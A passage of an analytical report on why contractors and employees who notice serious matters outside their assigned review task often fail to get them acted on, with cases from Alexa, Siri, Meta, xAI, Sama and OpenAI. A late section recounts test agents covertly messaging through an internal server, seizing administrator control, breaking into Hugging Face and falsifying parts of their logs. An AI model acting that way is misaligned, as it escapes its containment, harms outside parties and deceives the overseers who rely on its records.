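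| Measure | Vendor's employee | Self-employed reviewer | A user's threat to one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Directive, with the AI Act | Yes | Yes | Not by itself |
| California SB 53 | Unlikely | No | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Probably | Yes | Perhaps, if the company fails to respond |

The last entry depends on how courts would read the bill. If a reviewer reports a threat and the client does nothing, a complaint about that inaction might count as reporting a failure to respond to a danger from the use of AI. The original report is harder to fit into that wording, because the client hasn't yet failed to respond.

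Many reviewers also live outside the EU and the United States. A moderator in Nairobi or Manila who loses a contract after speaking up would probably have to rely on local law, even if the client is in San Francisco.

### One category the law requires companies to report

American law treats child sexual abuse differently from other dangers. Under section 2258A of the federal criminal code, an online service provider that has actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) as soon as reasonably possible. In 2024 Congress extended the duty to child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors. A provider with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that.

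Anthropic may share data to prevent serious harm, but it promises in its usage policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, that it "will report" child sexual abuse material it detects, including AI-generated images, as well as attempts to coerce or entice a minor. It finds known images by hash-matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with fingerprints of material already on record. This method can't recognise a new image or a written plan to approach a child, but other software might, and so might a person reading the conversation for another purpose.

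The statute puts the reporting duty on the provider, doesn't mention contractors who rate chatbot replies, and doesn't require the provider to search for material. But a company could find it awkward to argue that it knew nothing about an image its own contractor had opened and described to a supervisor. Its lawyers' safest course is to include this category in every reviewer's guide, along with a way to reach someone who can file the report. No published source shows whether Project Lily's guide does this.

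The duty is workable partly because the category is fairly well defined and all the reports go to one organisation. If companies were instead fined for failing to report "anything serious", they could protect themselves only by reporting almost everything, including jokes and diary entries.

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is less settled whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service. If it does, a company that failed to pass on a contractor's report of a plan to kill someone could hardly defend itself by arguing that looking for threats was outside the contractor's assigned work.

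## Case reports of outsourced reviewers of AI products

Since 2019, journalists have found several people who came across something serious or private while transcribing, rating or labelling material for an AI product. Their accounts are the nearest thing to direct evidence on out-of-scope flags. Most of these accounts came from reporting on privacy, so they are often vague about what a worker could have done with the information.

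### Voice assistants in 2019

In April 2019, Bloomberg revealed that thousands of people around the world listened to recordings from Amazon's Echo speakers to improve the Alexa voice assistant. According to Privacy International's *Hey Alexa, what do Amazon workers know about me?*, a mix of contractors and Amazon employees transcribed and annotated the recordings. Two of them heard what they believed was a sexual assault.

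Amazon said it had procedures for workers who hear something distressing. But two workers in Romania told Bloomberg that when they asked for guidance on such cases, they were told it "wasn't Amazon's job to interfere". This suggests that someone senior to them thought a possible crime on a recording was not the company's concern. The story doesn't establish that Amazon learned of a particular assault and declined to act, because these workers may not be the two who heard the apparent assault. Amazon's statement could also be true if its procedures were meant to support the listener rather than the person on the recording.

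Futurism reports that workers sometimes shared disturbing recordings in internal chat rooms as "a way of relieving stress". Several people could therefore know about a recording without any of them having the authority to act on it. Amazon said these workers had no direct access to information that identified speakers, so a worker who wanted to identify one would have needed help from elsewhere in the company.

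In July 2019, the Guardian reported that contractors who graded Siri, Apple's voice assistant, regularly overheard doctors' appointments, drug deals and couples having sex. Their job was to determine whether a user had said "Hey, Siri" or whether something else, such as the sound of a zipper, had activated it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). According to Fox News, the Guardian's source said that graders reported accidental activations "but only as a technical problem" and had no specific instructions for sensitive recordings. A grader who overheard a drug deal could report the accidental activation but not the conversation.

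Many of the clips lasted only a few seconds, according to Engadget's *Apple contractors frequently hear sensitive info in Siri recordings* (2019), so graders would often have had too little context to distinguish a drug deal from a joke about one. Apple replied that its reviewers worked in secure facilities under strict confidentiality requirements (MacRumors, 2019). This reply addresses the risk of leaks but not what a grader should do after hearing a possible crime.

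### A flag that reached Apple

Another Siri contractor, Thomas le Bonniec, did report what he heard. His first-person account in the Tech Worker Handbook, *Thomas le Bonniec*, describes correcting Siri's transcripts in Cork, Ireland, for a vendor called GlobeTech. His target was 1,300 recordings a day, which left about 22 seconds for each over eight hours. During training, managers warned that some recordings would be criminal or disturbing, and said workers should speak to a manager about one only if they found it emotionally distressing.

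After some weeks he heard a recording of a person describing a sexual fantasy about children. He told the Apple manager who worked in the same office, and the manager thanked him. The next morning his GlobeTech manager told him that somebody else had listened to the recording to check his report, asked whether he needed support, and gave him a helpline number. The helpline operator mainly wanted to know whether he was suicidal. She also asked why he hadn't called the police. He writes that nobody at Apple or GlobeTech had suggested it. He quit about a week later.

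In the ethnographies, workers' concerns usually went no further than the vendor. Le Bonniec's reached the client the same day, but the response, relayed through the vendor, was a question about his own wellbeing. The training may explain this, because if distress is the only accepted reason for raising a recording, a manager can reasonably think that helping the worker settles the matter.

By Le Bonniec's own account, someone checked the recording, so Turner (2022) overstates the case in *Apple Whistleblower Thomas Le Bonniec* when he writes that Le Bonniec's superiors did nothing. The person who checked it may have decided that a fantasy wasn't evidence of a crime, or may have passed it to another team without telling Le Bonniec. He couldn't follow it up himself, because the recording was two to four months old, came from another country and had no name attached. Apple might have been able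 to trace it, because according to its *Improving Siri's privacy protections* (2019), it kept each device's data linked to a random identifier for six months.

Le Bonniec wrote this account while campaigning against Apple, and it gives only his side. But it includes details that favor Apple, such as the manager's thanks and the second listener, which makes it more believable.

### Google Assistant and the changes that followed

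Another reviewer, working for a Google subcontractor, had to describe a recording of a woman in "definite distress", according to *Google employees are eavesdropping, even in your living room*, a report by the Belgian public broadcaster VRT NWS. VRT learned that reviewers had no clear guidelines for such cases. They received specific directions only for account numbers and passwords, which they had to mark as sensitive.

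Google removed user names from the recordings, but reviewers had to look up any names and addresses they couldn't spell, so they often discovered who was speaking. A reviewer could therefore learn where a frightened person lived without knowing whom to tell. After the story came out, Google said it would investigate the contractor who had shared the recordings, according to ITPro's *Google defends eavesdropping on smart speaker recordings*.

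All three companies changed their practices that summer. Apple suspended grading, then announced that it would keep audio only from users who opted in, let only its own employees listen, and try to delete any recording Siri had made by accident. TechCrunch reports that Google also suspended human review, at least for a time, while Amazon kept its reviewers. According to GeekWire, Amazon gave users a setting that stops people from listening to their recordings.

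These measures dealt with the complaint that strangers were listening, but none of them gave the remaining reviewers a way to report a danger. Accidental recordings are the kind most likely to contain something the speaker wanted to hide. Deleting them protects privacy, and few people would want the police to depend on recordings a phone made by mistake, but it also means that fewer serious matters will reach a reviewer.

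The later legal cases against Apple were also about privacy. The company paid $95 million to settle a lawsuit that began after the Guardian's story, according to Scientific American's *Is Your Tech Listening?*. Bloomberg's *Apple Faces Probe in France Over Voice Recordings Made by Siri* (2025) reports that Paris prosecutors referred an investigation of Siri's recordings to France's cybercrime office in October 2025.

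### Reading chats for Meta and xAI

In August 2025, Business Insider published interviews with four contractors whose job was to improve Meta's chatbot by reading people's conversations with it. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) reports that the contractors got the work through two platforms, Alignerr and Outlier. Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies* reports that they repeatedly saw users' names, phone numbers and email addresses, and that two of them saw selfies users had sent.

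The contractors described personal details rather than dangers, so their interviews are poor evidence of how they would respond to a threat. The interviews are still relevant to whether anyone could act on a flag. Project Lily's reviewers don't see usernames, whereas a Meta contractor who read a threat might have the user's phone number on the same screen.

The safeguards Meta cited in reply, such as instructions on handling personal data, are meant to protect privacy, as are Google's directions on passwords. A contractor who has been told a lot about privacy and nothing about emergencies might reasonably conclude that they should leave anything personal alone.

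The "tutors" who trained Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, saw much worse material. Business Insider interviewed more than 30 current and former workers for a September 2025 report, and 12 of them had come across sexually explicit material. This included users' requests for AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged* (2025). Some tutors transcribed users' conversations with Grok for Project Rabbit, which one worker compared to "eavesdropping". xAI paused the project in spring 2025, resumed it after giving Grok a "sexy" mode, and ended it that August, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI faced internal controversy over ‘Project Rabbit’*.

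Storyboard18 calls these workers xAI employees, so outsourcing may have had little to do with their experience. They belong in the comparison because they did a similar task to the contractors at other companies.

Explicit material was part of the job at xAI. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* reports that the company asked its human data team to sign a waiver. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, told Business Insider that a company that draws no hard line at unpleasant content ends up with "more gray areas". It can then be hard to tell an illegal request from a legal one, for example when a character's age is unclear.

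Tutors encountered such material, but they may still have had somewhere to report it. xAI was legally required to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it had a strong reason to want tutors to flag it. It is unclear whether xAI had enough people to handle those flags. The Washington Post reports that xAI's AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, but that team was responsible for major harms such as cyberweapons, and someone else may have handled abuse material. xAI did not respond to the newspaper's detailed request for comment.

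### Footage from Meta's smart glasses

Sama, the Nairobi vendor that once moderated Facebook posts, later labelled footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses to train Meta's AI to interpret it. On 27 February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published interviews with some of the workers. They had seen bank cards, people using the toilet and people having sex, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses*. In one clip, a man left his glasses on a bedside table before his wife came in and undressed.

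The workers labelling the footage understood what they were looking at. One of them reasoned that the people in the videos couldn't have known about the recording, or they wouldn't have made it. Gioino (2026) reports in *Meta promised it wouldn't spy on you with its AI smart glasses* that Meta said it filters the footage before contractors see it, to protect people's privacy. If so, the filter was missing some very private scenes, and the workers were well placed to tell Meta.

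Sama's workers apparently didn't feel free to ask questions. "If you start asking questions, you are gone," one told the Swedish reporters, as quoted by Futurism. The staff had also signed strict confidentiality agreements. The reporters met one nervous man at a Nairobi hotel and wrote that he could lose everything if his employer found out, according to Daring Fireball's *Low-Wage Contractors in Kenya See What Users See* (2026).

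These quotations don't show that Sama ever dismissed anyone for asking about the footage, but the fear of dismissal alone could keep workers quiet. More surprisingly, some of them then spoke to a newspaper, which was surely riskier than asking a supervisor. They may have thought only publicity would change anything. An anonymous interview might also have felt safer than asking a manager who knew their names.

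The publicity had effects that an internal flag probably would not have had. On 4 March, two people filed a class action in the United States, accusing Meta of not disclosing that workers in Kenya labelled the videos. Kenya's data protection office confirmed on 31 March that it was investigating, according to HapaKenya (2026). Digital Trends reports that the British regulator called the situation "concerning" in a letter to Meta. The plaintiffs later amended their complaint to address bystanders as well as buyers of the glasses, one of their lawyers told Fortune (2026).

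### Why Meta ended the contract

Meta then ended its contract with Sama. On 16 April, 48 days after the Swedish investigation appeared, Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 employees. The company said it had tried and failed to keep the work, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). The journalist Caleb Sama reports in *Sama to Lay Off 1,100 Workers in Kenya After Meta Contract Ends* (2026) that most of the affected employees had worked directly on the Meta contract.

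Meta said it cancelled the contract because Sama "don't meet our standards", according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw*. Sama replied that it had met every standard and that Meta had never told it otherwise. A Kenyan workers' organisation believes that Meta wanted to silence staff who had spoken publicly, an allegation Meta didn't answer.

Meta may have been punishing Sama because its workers talked. It might also have wanted to distance itself from a scandal, or have decided that a vendor whose staff describe customers' footage to journalists can't keep the footage private. In all three cases the disclosures helped end the contract, but only the first would be retaliation. Sama's work may also have been poor, and HapaKenya mentions speculation that Meta was retreating from Kenya, where petitioners in court cases are seeking more than $1.6 billion.

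Timing is the main evidence that the disclosures mattered. Shopifreaks' *Sama, a Nairobi-based AI outsourcing firm* (2026) adds that Meta had already paused its work with Sama in March, after the allegations. If that is right, the publicity probably played some part. But the source is a short summary on an e-commerce news site, and it doesn't give Meta's motive.

An outside assessment of Sama doesn't settle the matter either. Fairwork (2025), which rates companies' working conditions, gave Sama 3 out of 10 for 2024/2025 but also recorded 22 changes or commitments that it considered progress. The score concerns how Sama treated its workers, whereas Meta's complaint could have been about anything from label quality to security.

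The layoffs don't confirm the worker's hunch about asking questions, although Futurism wrote that it seemed to be correct. The worker feared losing their own job for asking questions at work, whereas Sama laid off more than a thousand people after a newspaper article, and most of them had presumably never spoken to a reporter.

Other reviewers may still take what happened at Sama as a warning. They may worry about their colleagues' jobs as well as their own, and those colleagues have a reason to discourage anyone who seems likely to talk. This should deter people from going to the press much more than from telling a supervisor, unless they expect the client to blame the vendor for any bad news.

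In November 2026, Sama told creditors that it was winding down and liquidating its assets, citing lawsuits, according to *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026).

### Where the concerns stopped

| Case | Task | What else they met | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | Transcribe and annotate speech | An apparent sexual assault | Two workers asked for guidance on such cases | They heard that it wasn't Amazon's job |
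| Siri, the Guardian's source | Judge whether Siri woke correctly | Apparent drug deals | Told the Guardian | Apple suspended grading |
| Siri, le Bonniec | Correct transcripts | A sexual fantasy about children | Told an Apple manager | A second person listened; any further action is unknown |
| Google Assistant | Transcribe speech | A woman in distress | Told VRT; any internal report is unknown | Google suspended human review |
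| Meta AI | Read and assess chats | Names, phone numbers, selfies | Told Business Insider; any internal report is unknown | Meta defended its safeguards |
| xAI | Transcribe and train Grok | Requests for child sexual abuse material | Told Business Insider; any internal report is unknown | Unknown |
| Smart glasses | Label footage | Naked people, bank cards | Told Swedish newspapers | Lawsuit, investigations, end of the contract |

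Every worker in the table noticed what was on the recording or screen, so better training in what to look for would not have helped them, though it might help other reviewers.

The Siri graders and the Google subcontractor's staff lacked instructions on escalation. A sentence in their guidelines naming someone to contact might have been enough. That probably wouldn't have been enough at Sama, where workers feared the consequences of speaking up. The Alexa workers in Romania did find someone to ask, but the answer they received was likely to discourage them from asking again.

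Le Bonniec got the furthest. He noticed the recording, judged it serious and told the client, so four of the five steps from transcript to action succeeded. But the recipient had no clear duty to think about the children as well as about him. The fifth step may still have succeeded without his knowing.

### What press reports leave out

All these cases became public because a worker spoke to a journalist or published an account, so they are a very unusual sample. Reviewers who miss a threat can't talk about it because they don't know it was there, and those whose flags led to a prompt investigation have little to complain about and may have signed confidentiality agreements.

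The table below shows how misleading the result can be. It follows 1,000 serious recordings that reach reviewers, and all its figures are invented.

| What happened | Recordings | Chance of reaching the press | Press reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer didn't notice | 600 | 0% | 0 |
| The reviewer noticed and said nothing | 200 | 1% | 2 |
| The reviewer flagged it and the company acted | 150 | 0% | 0 |
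| The reviewer flagged it and the company ignored it | 50 | 10% | 5 |

In this example, the company acted on three-quarters of the flags. But someone who read all seven press reports would find five ignored flags and no successful ones, and might conclude that companies never act on them. The largest problem was that reviewers missed 600 of the recordings, which they could not have told a newspaper about.

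Collecting more press reports wouldn't show how many flags are ignored, because nobody outside the companies knows what share of cases reaches the press. Five reported cases could mean 50 in total if one in ten is reported, or 500 if one in a hundred is. We also can't estimate a rate for tutors in general from the 12 out of more than 30 xAI workers who described explicit material, since people with something disturbing to describe may be keener to talk to a reporter.

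Successes do sometimes become public. Anthropic's referral of the woman in Florida did, because it ended in an arrest. But that case started with software and a safety team. If a contractor rating replies had raised it instead, the news reports might never have mentioned the contractor.

The cases are better evidence of how reviewers are instructed than of what happens to their reports. Le Bonniec's managers presumably gave the same training to everyone who started with him, so his description of it probably applies to many graders. Their handling of his report, however, is only one example of how a flag was treated.

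## Case reports of employees and outside investigators

Most of the reviewers who described their work to journalists worked for vendors, but AI companies' own employees offer a comparison. If employees also miss serious matters, or can't get anyone to act on them, the vendor's contract can't be the whole cause of these failures, though it may still make them worse. The best-documented cases all come from OpenAI, which also faces most of the lawsuits over harm to chatbot users, so they may be a poor guide to other companies.

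### What OpenAI's investigators were looking for

In the spring of 2025, some ChatGPT users came to believe strange things. The chatbot told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and a mother in Maine that she could talk to spirits. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died.

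OpenAI's investigations team at the time was looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations (covert campaigns to sway opinion in another country) and, as the law requires, child exploitation material. It wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. This account comes from Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously.

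The investigators probably saw few such conversations, rather than seeing many and ignoring them. Later in 2025, OpenAI's safety staff analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people. At that rate, someone who read the chats of 2,400 random users would find one or two such users. An investigator who opened only accounts suspected of fraud might never find one. Hardly any of these conversations reached a reviewer, so the failure came at the first of the five steps from transcript to action.

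OpenAI's leaders first heard of the problem in March 2025, when Sam Altman, the chief executive, and others began receiving emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman forwarded some to a few senior colleagues and asked them to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the emails put the behaviour "on our radar".

A user named Brooks, whose conversations with ChatGPT had fed his delusions, repeatedly described the psychological harm to OpenAI's support teams and sent them excerpts. According to Fortune (2025), Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, found that the replies were mostly generic or irrelevant. Support gave Brooks advice about personalisation settings instead of escalating his case to the Trust & Safety team. Adler also said that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect ChatGPT validating Brooks too much,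 but that nobody had connected their output to the rest of the company's safety work.

Brooks had noticed the problem himself, so support only needed to forward his message. It is unclear whether the people who answered him were employees, because OpenAI also lets outside providers open users' content to give support. His case is therefore better evidence about how narrow jobs limit escalation than about how contracts do.

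Some OpenAI employees had seen the danger before ChatGPT existed. In 2020, the companion app Replika was using OpenAI's technology, and many of its users fell in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the technology answered questions about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff argued about companion apps in memos and on Slack. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for "adult content".

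Krueger's concern reached people who could change the rules. But a ban on sexual content doesn't address a lonely user's dependence on a chatbot, and four years later the investigations team still wasn't looking for distress. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

A team assigned to judge ChatGPT's tone had no more success. In April 2025, OpenAI tested several versions of an update to its GPT-4o model on some of its users, who preferred one known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Model Behavior team then tried HH and thought it felt off, because it flattered users and was too eager to keep them talking. Its members set up a Slack channel about the problem. Noticing such faults was part of the team's job, and it had told its colleagues about this one, but OpenAI gave more weight to the usage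 figures and released HH on 25 April. It withdrew the update two days later after users mocked its flattery.

OpenAI now searches for discussions of suicide and self-harm, but a wider search produces more material to read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that can't keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. Having a danger on the team's list makes little difference if nobody opens the conversation in time.

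### The Tumbler Ridge decision

According to the authorities, on 10 February 2026 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and a staff member at a school, injured around two dozen other people, and killed herself.

OpenAI's software flagged a mass shooter's ChatGPT account eight months before the shooting, after she described gun violence over several days in June 2025. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, and management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Employees had urged leaders to warn the police, according to Christian's *OpenAI Flagged a Mass Shooter’s Troubling Conversations With ChatGPT Before the Incident*.

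These articles summarise the same report in the Wall Street Journal, so they don't confirm each other. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, also relies on the Journal but writes that the dozen staff decided not to alert anyone. That would place the failure in the staff's own decision rather than in their leaders' refusal to report. Altman's apology to the town for the company's failure to alert the authorities fits either version.

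A spokesperson said the chats had not met OpenAI's threshold for a referral, which The Decoder quotes as a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The attack came eight months after the flag, so someone who read "imminent" strictly might have declined to refer her even if her intentions had been fairly clear. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria but kept the word "imminent".

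There was a reasonable case for caution. Suppose, to invent a figure, that one in 300 users who write violent scenarios like hers goes on to attack someone. Referring all of them would send the police to 299 harmless people, some of them novelists or frightened teenagers, for each attacker. But the police may know things about a person that OpenAI doesn't, such as whether there are guns in the house. That could make it easier for them than for OpenAI to tell a dangerous user from a harmless one.

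OpenAI has apparently applied its threshold strictly. According to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, another summary of the Journal's reporting, the company typically refers 15 to 30 cases to the police each year. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, which works out to roughly one referral a year for every 27 to 53 million users. At one meeting, staff reportedly pushed for more referrals while the legal team argued for users' privacy, so the disagreement over Van Rootselaar doesn't seem to have been isolated.

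OpenAI closed Van Rootselaar's account. A ban is quick and needs no contact with the police, but it also ends the conversation that reviewers could read. She opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT, and OpenAI says it didn't learn of that account until after the shooting. A dozen people had debated her first account, but nothing she wrote on the second seems to have reached any of them.

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026, and people who were at the school filed 30 more complaints on 2 September. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegation that the company's investigators judged the chats a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The September complaints also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations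 and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators, and that Altman ratified the decision.

Kwon told Bond that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the decision, and that political or public relations considerations had played no part. He said that the investigators and the legal department both report to him. The complaint that Bond quotes makes its claim about Lehane "on information and belief", which means that the plaintiffs believe it but don't claim to know it firsthand. So the public evidence that public relations staff overruled the investigators is thin. But whether the investigators recommended a referral matters more for judging if speaking up worked, and in the statements that Bond quotes, Kwon doesn't deny that they did.

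If the investigators did recommend reporting the danger, four of the five steps succeeded. The chats reached reviewers, who recognised the danger, thought it should be reported and told people with the authority to act. In that case, better training or a better reporting button would not have changed the outcome, but a different rule, or a different person applying it, might have.

Tim Marple, who worked on the investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people who examine these safety systems are "the same people who make money from it", and that companies should have to report violent threats. Marple now co-directs a nonprofit that works on AI risks. He left the team before June 2025, so he was commenting on how such decisions work in general rather than on this one. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, has called for a national legal threshold at which AI companies would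 have to alert the authorities, which would leave executives less discretion.

This refusal became public because a massacre followed. OpenAI's leaders may have turned down many similar recommendations about people who never hurt anyone, and those decisions would look sensible if we knew about them.

### Three warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's employees also missed the importance of signs that AI agents were communicating through the company's own systems. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI intended to keep agents in such tests off the open internet and unable to talk to each other, but agents had been exchanging messages since May through an internal server that supplied them with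 software. Staff saw signs of this three times before the break-in, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

The first messages looked fairly harmless. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that couldn't find a file it needed left a note that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began adding their own. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and saw that agents had reached the internet when they weren't allowed to. OpenAI doesn't name the team, describe its responsibilities, or say whether it told anyone.

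On 27 June, a cybersecurity monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program checks many computers on a network for services that respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the server as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The responders may have had an understandable reason. ExploitGym is a hacking test, so an alert from it has an innocent explanation, and stopping every such run would block a lot of legitimate research. OpenAI doesn't give this reason, but it would fit the experiments in which people become less willing to raise an alarm when real dangers are rare. It is only a partial explanation, because a hacking test doesn't explain why agents would leave each other messages.

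Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the server, and the resulting alert brought in responders the next day. This time they found that the agents had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline and cancelled the agents' credentials that day. OpenAI reported the security flaw to the software's maker on 6 July and resumed its own cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

This was a quick and fairly thorough response to a compromised server. But OpenAI concedes that the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" at that time to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. At least some responders had known about the board since 27 June. The information did not get from the people who investigated alerts to the leaders in charge of that work, even though there was no vendor between them.

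OpenAI says that leaders missed the significance but doesn't fully explain why. A plausible explanation is that the responders treated each alert as a security problem, and so asked who had got into the server and how to shut them out. Perhaps nobody on call had the job of asking why agents were cooperating on a scheme that nobody had given them. OpenAI says it is separately reviewing how it handles "alignment incidents" in training and testing, meaning cases in which a model's behaviour departs from what its developers want. It also plans to centralise its response to incidents. Both measures would make sense if responsibility had been unclear, though a company would probably announce similar ones after any large failure.

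On 8 July, the day after the tests resumed, agents set up a new message board by a different method. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an attacker had got in, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were probably the attackers.

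It is hard to know whether acting on the earlier warnings would have prevented the break-in. The July agents got out through a previously unknown security flaw, so closing the first flaw earlier would not have stopped them. However, OpenAI mentions that some of these agents were in training while the first message board existed. If the people who noticed the board in May had raised it as a problem with how the model was learning to behave, OpenAI might have corrected the behaviour before July.

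OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But those signals look clearer now than they did then, so to judge the staff fairly, we would need to know how many other odd alerts they handled in those six weeks that led to nothing.

### Investigators who published the limits of their scope

OpenAI then invited outsiders to examine what the agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control. Their remit was also narrow, but they described its limits on the second page of their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

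OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators concentrated on 7 July onwards. They had seven questions to answer about the agents' behaviour. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation process and planned fixes.

The first of the three warnings, the observation on 26 May, came before the start date. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July fall within the dates, but the investigators were asked what the agents did, so they were apparently not meant to assess the decision to let the run continue. Their report can't explain why OpenAI's staff missed the significance of the message board, and they don't suggest that it can.

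The narrow scope probably helped the investigators answer the questions it covered. They had six days at OpenAI to review about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They still established that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also found that agents had falsified parts of the record in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. Even a careful monitor who reads agents' logs could therefore miss an action that the log misreports.

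A reviewer who doesn't disclose a narrow remit leaves a misleading impression. Suppose a contractor judges only the tone of a chatbot's reply and gives it six out of seven, and the user's earlier messages contain a threat. A colleague who later sees that a person has read the conversation may assume that nothing in it was alarming. If Wijk and colleagues had described the July attack without stating the terms of their work, readers could likewise have assumed that independent experts had found nothing wrong with OpenAI's response.

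Because they published the limits, a journalist, a regulator or a member of OpenAI's board can see which questions nobody independent has answered and ask OpenAI about them. That isn't as good as having the answers, but it prevents people from thinking they already have them.

Stating a limitation can also persuade a client to remove it. OpenAI had planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises. After they noted in a draft report that their data was incomplete, the company invited them back and gave them a more complete set of transcripts. Its own response, however, stayed outside the scope of the investigation.

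OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could publicly describe the scope and terms of their work, a right that a typical confidentiality agreement does not give a contractor. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information, but the investigators began by stating that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they said so.

The investigators also faced some of the pressures that a vendor feels. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which the investigators valued at about $400,000. In a footnote, they write that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. They say they stand by their conclusions. A vendor that hopes to keep its contract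 has a similar reason to be tactful, but is unlikely to disclose this in writing.

### Which step failed

| Case | Part of their job? | Step that failed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in distress, early 2025 | No | Reaching a reviewer | The investigations team wasn't searching for distress |
| Brooks's complaints | Partly | Judging it reportable | Support sent generic advice |
| The GPT-4o update | Yes | Action | OpenAI released it despite the team's doubts |
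| Tumbler Ridge, first account | Yes | Action, in most accounts | Leaders chose a ban over a referral |
| Tumbler Ridge, second account | Yes | Reaching a reviewer | OpenAI didn't know about the account |
| Message board, 26 May | Unknown | Unknown, after noticing | A team saw it, and no response is on record |
| Message board, 27 June | Partly | Judging it serious | On-call staff let the run continue |
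| Message board, 5 July | Partly | Reporting | Responders fixed the server, but leaders didn't know about the board |

The METR and Redwood investigation isn't in the table, because nothing suggests that its members saw a danger and failed to report it. Some of the other entries are judgement calls. For example, the on-call staff of 27 June both noticed the activity and decided what to do about it, so their decision could also count as a failure to act.

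Failures like these can happen without a vendor's contract. The cases don't show that such a contract is harmless, because they can't be used to compare how often employees and contractors fail. In two of the best-known cases, the GPT-4o update and Tumbler Ridge, the problem fell within people's jobs, since the Model Behavior team was supposed to judge tone and the investigators were supposed to assess violent users. The message board case is closer to a contractor's position, because the responders had a defined task, did it competently, and came across something more important that wasn't quite part of it.

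Employees seem to have better access to people in charge. In June 2025, after the head of safety systems gave an internal talk about protecting vulnerable users, colleagues wrote to him on Slack or approached him at lunch to offer help, some with stories about their own relatives. A moderator in Manila can't reach him that way. Such access makes it easier to report a concern, but it didn't determine what happened next. If a contractor had read Van Rootselaar's chats in June 2025 and managed to get them to the investigators, the case would still have faced the same threshold.

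## Ways to get more out-of-scope concerns reported

Four of the seven fixes in the table below mainly encourage reviewers to report what they notice. The other three help a transcript reach a reader, or help the reader recognise a serious matter. None of the seven achieves much unless someone acts on the report. *Cross-role flagging* lets reviewers in any job report any concern to a team outside their line of management. A *generalist review tier* is a second group of readers who have no narrow rubric and look for anything of concern.

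| Fix | Step it mainly repairs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
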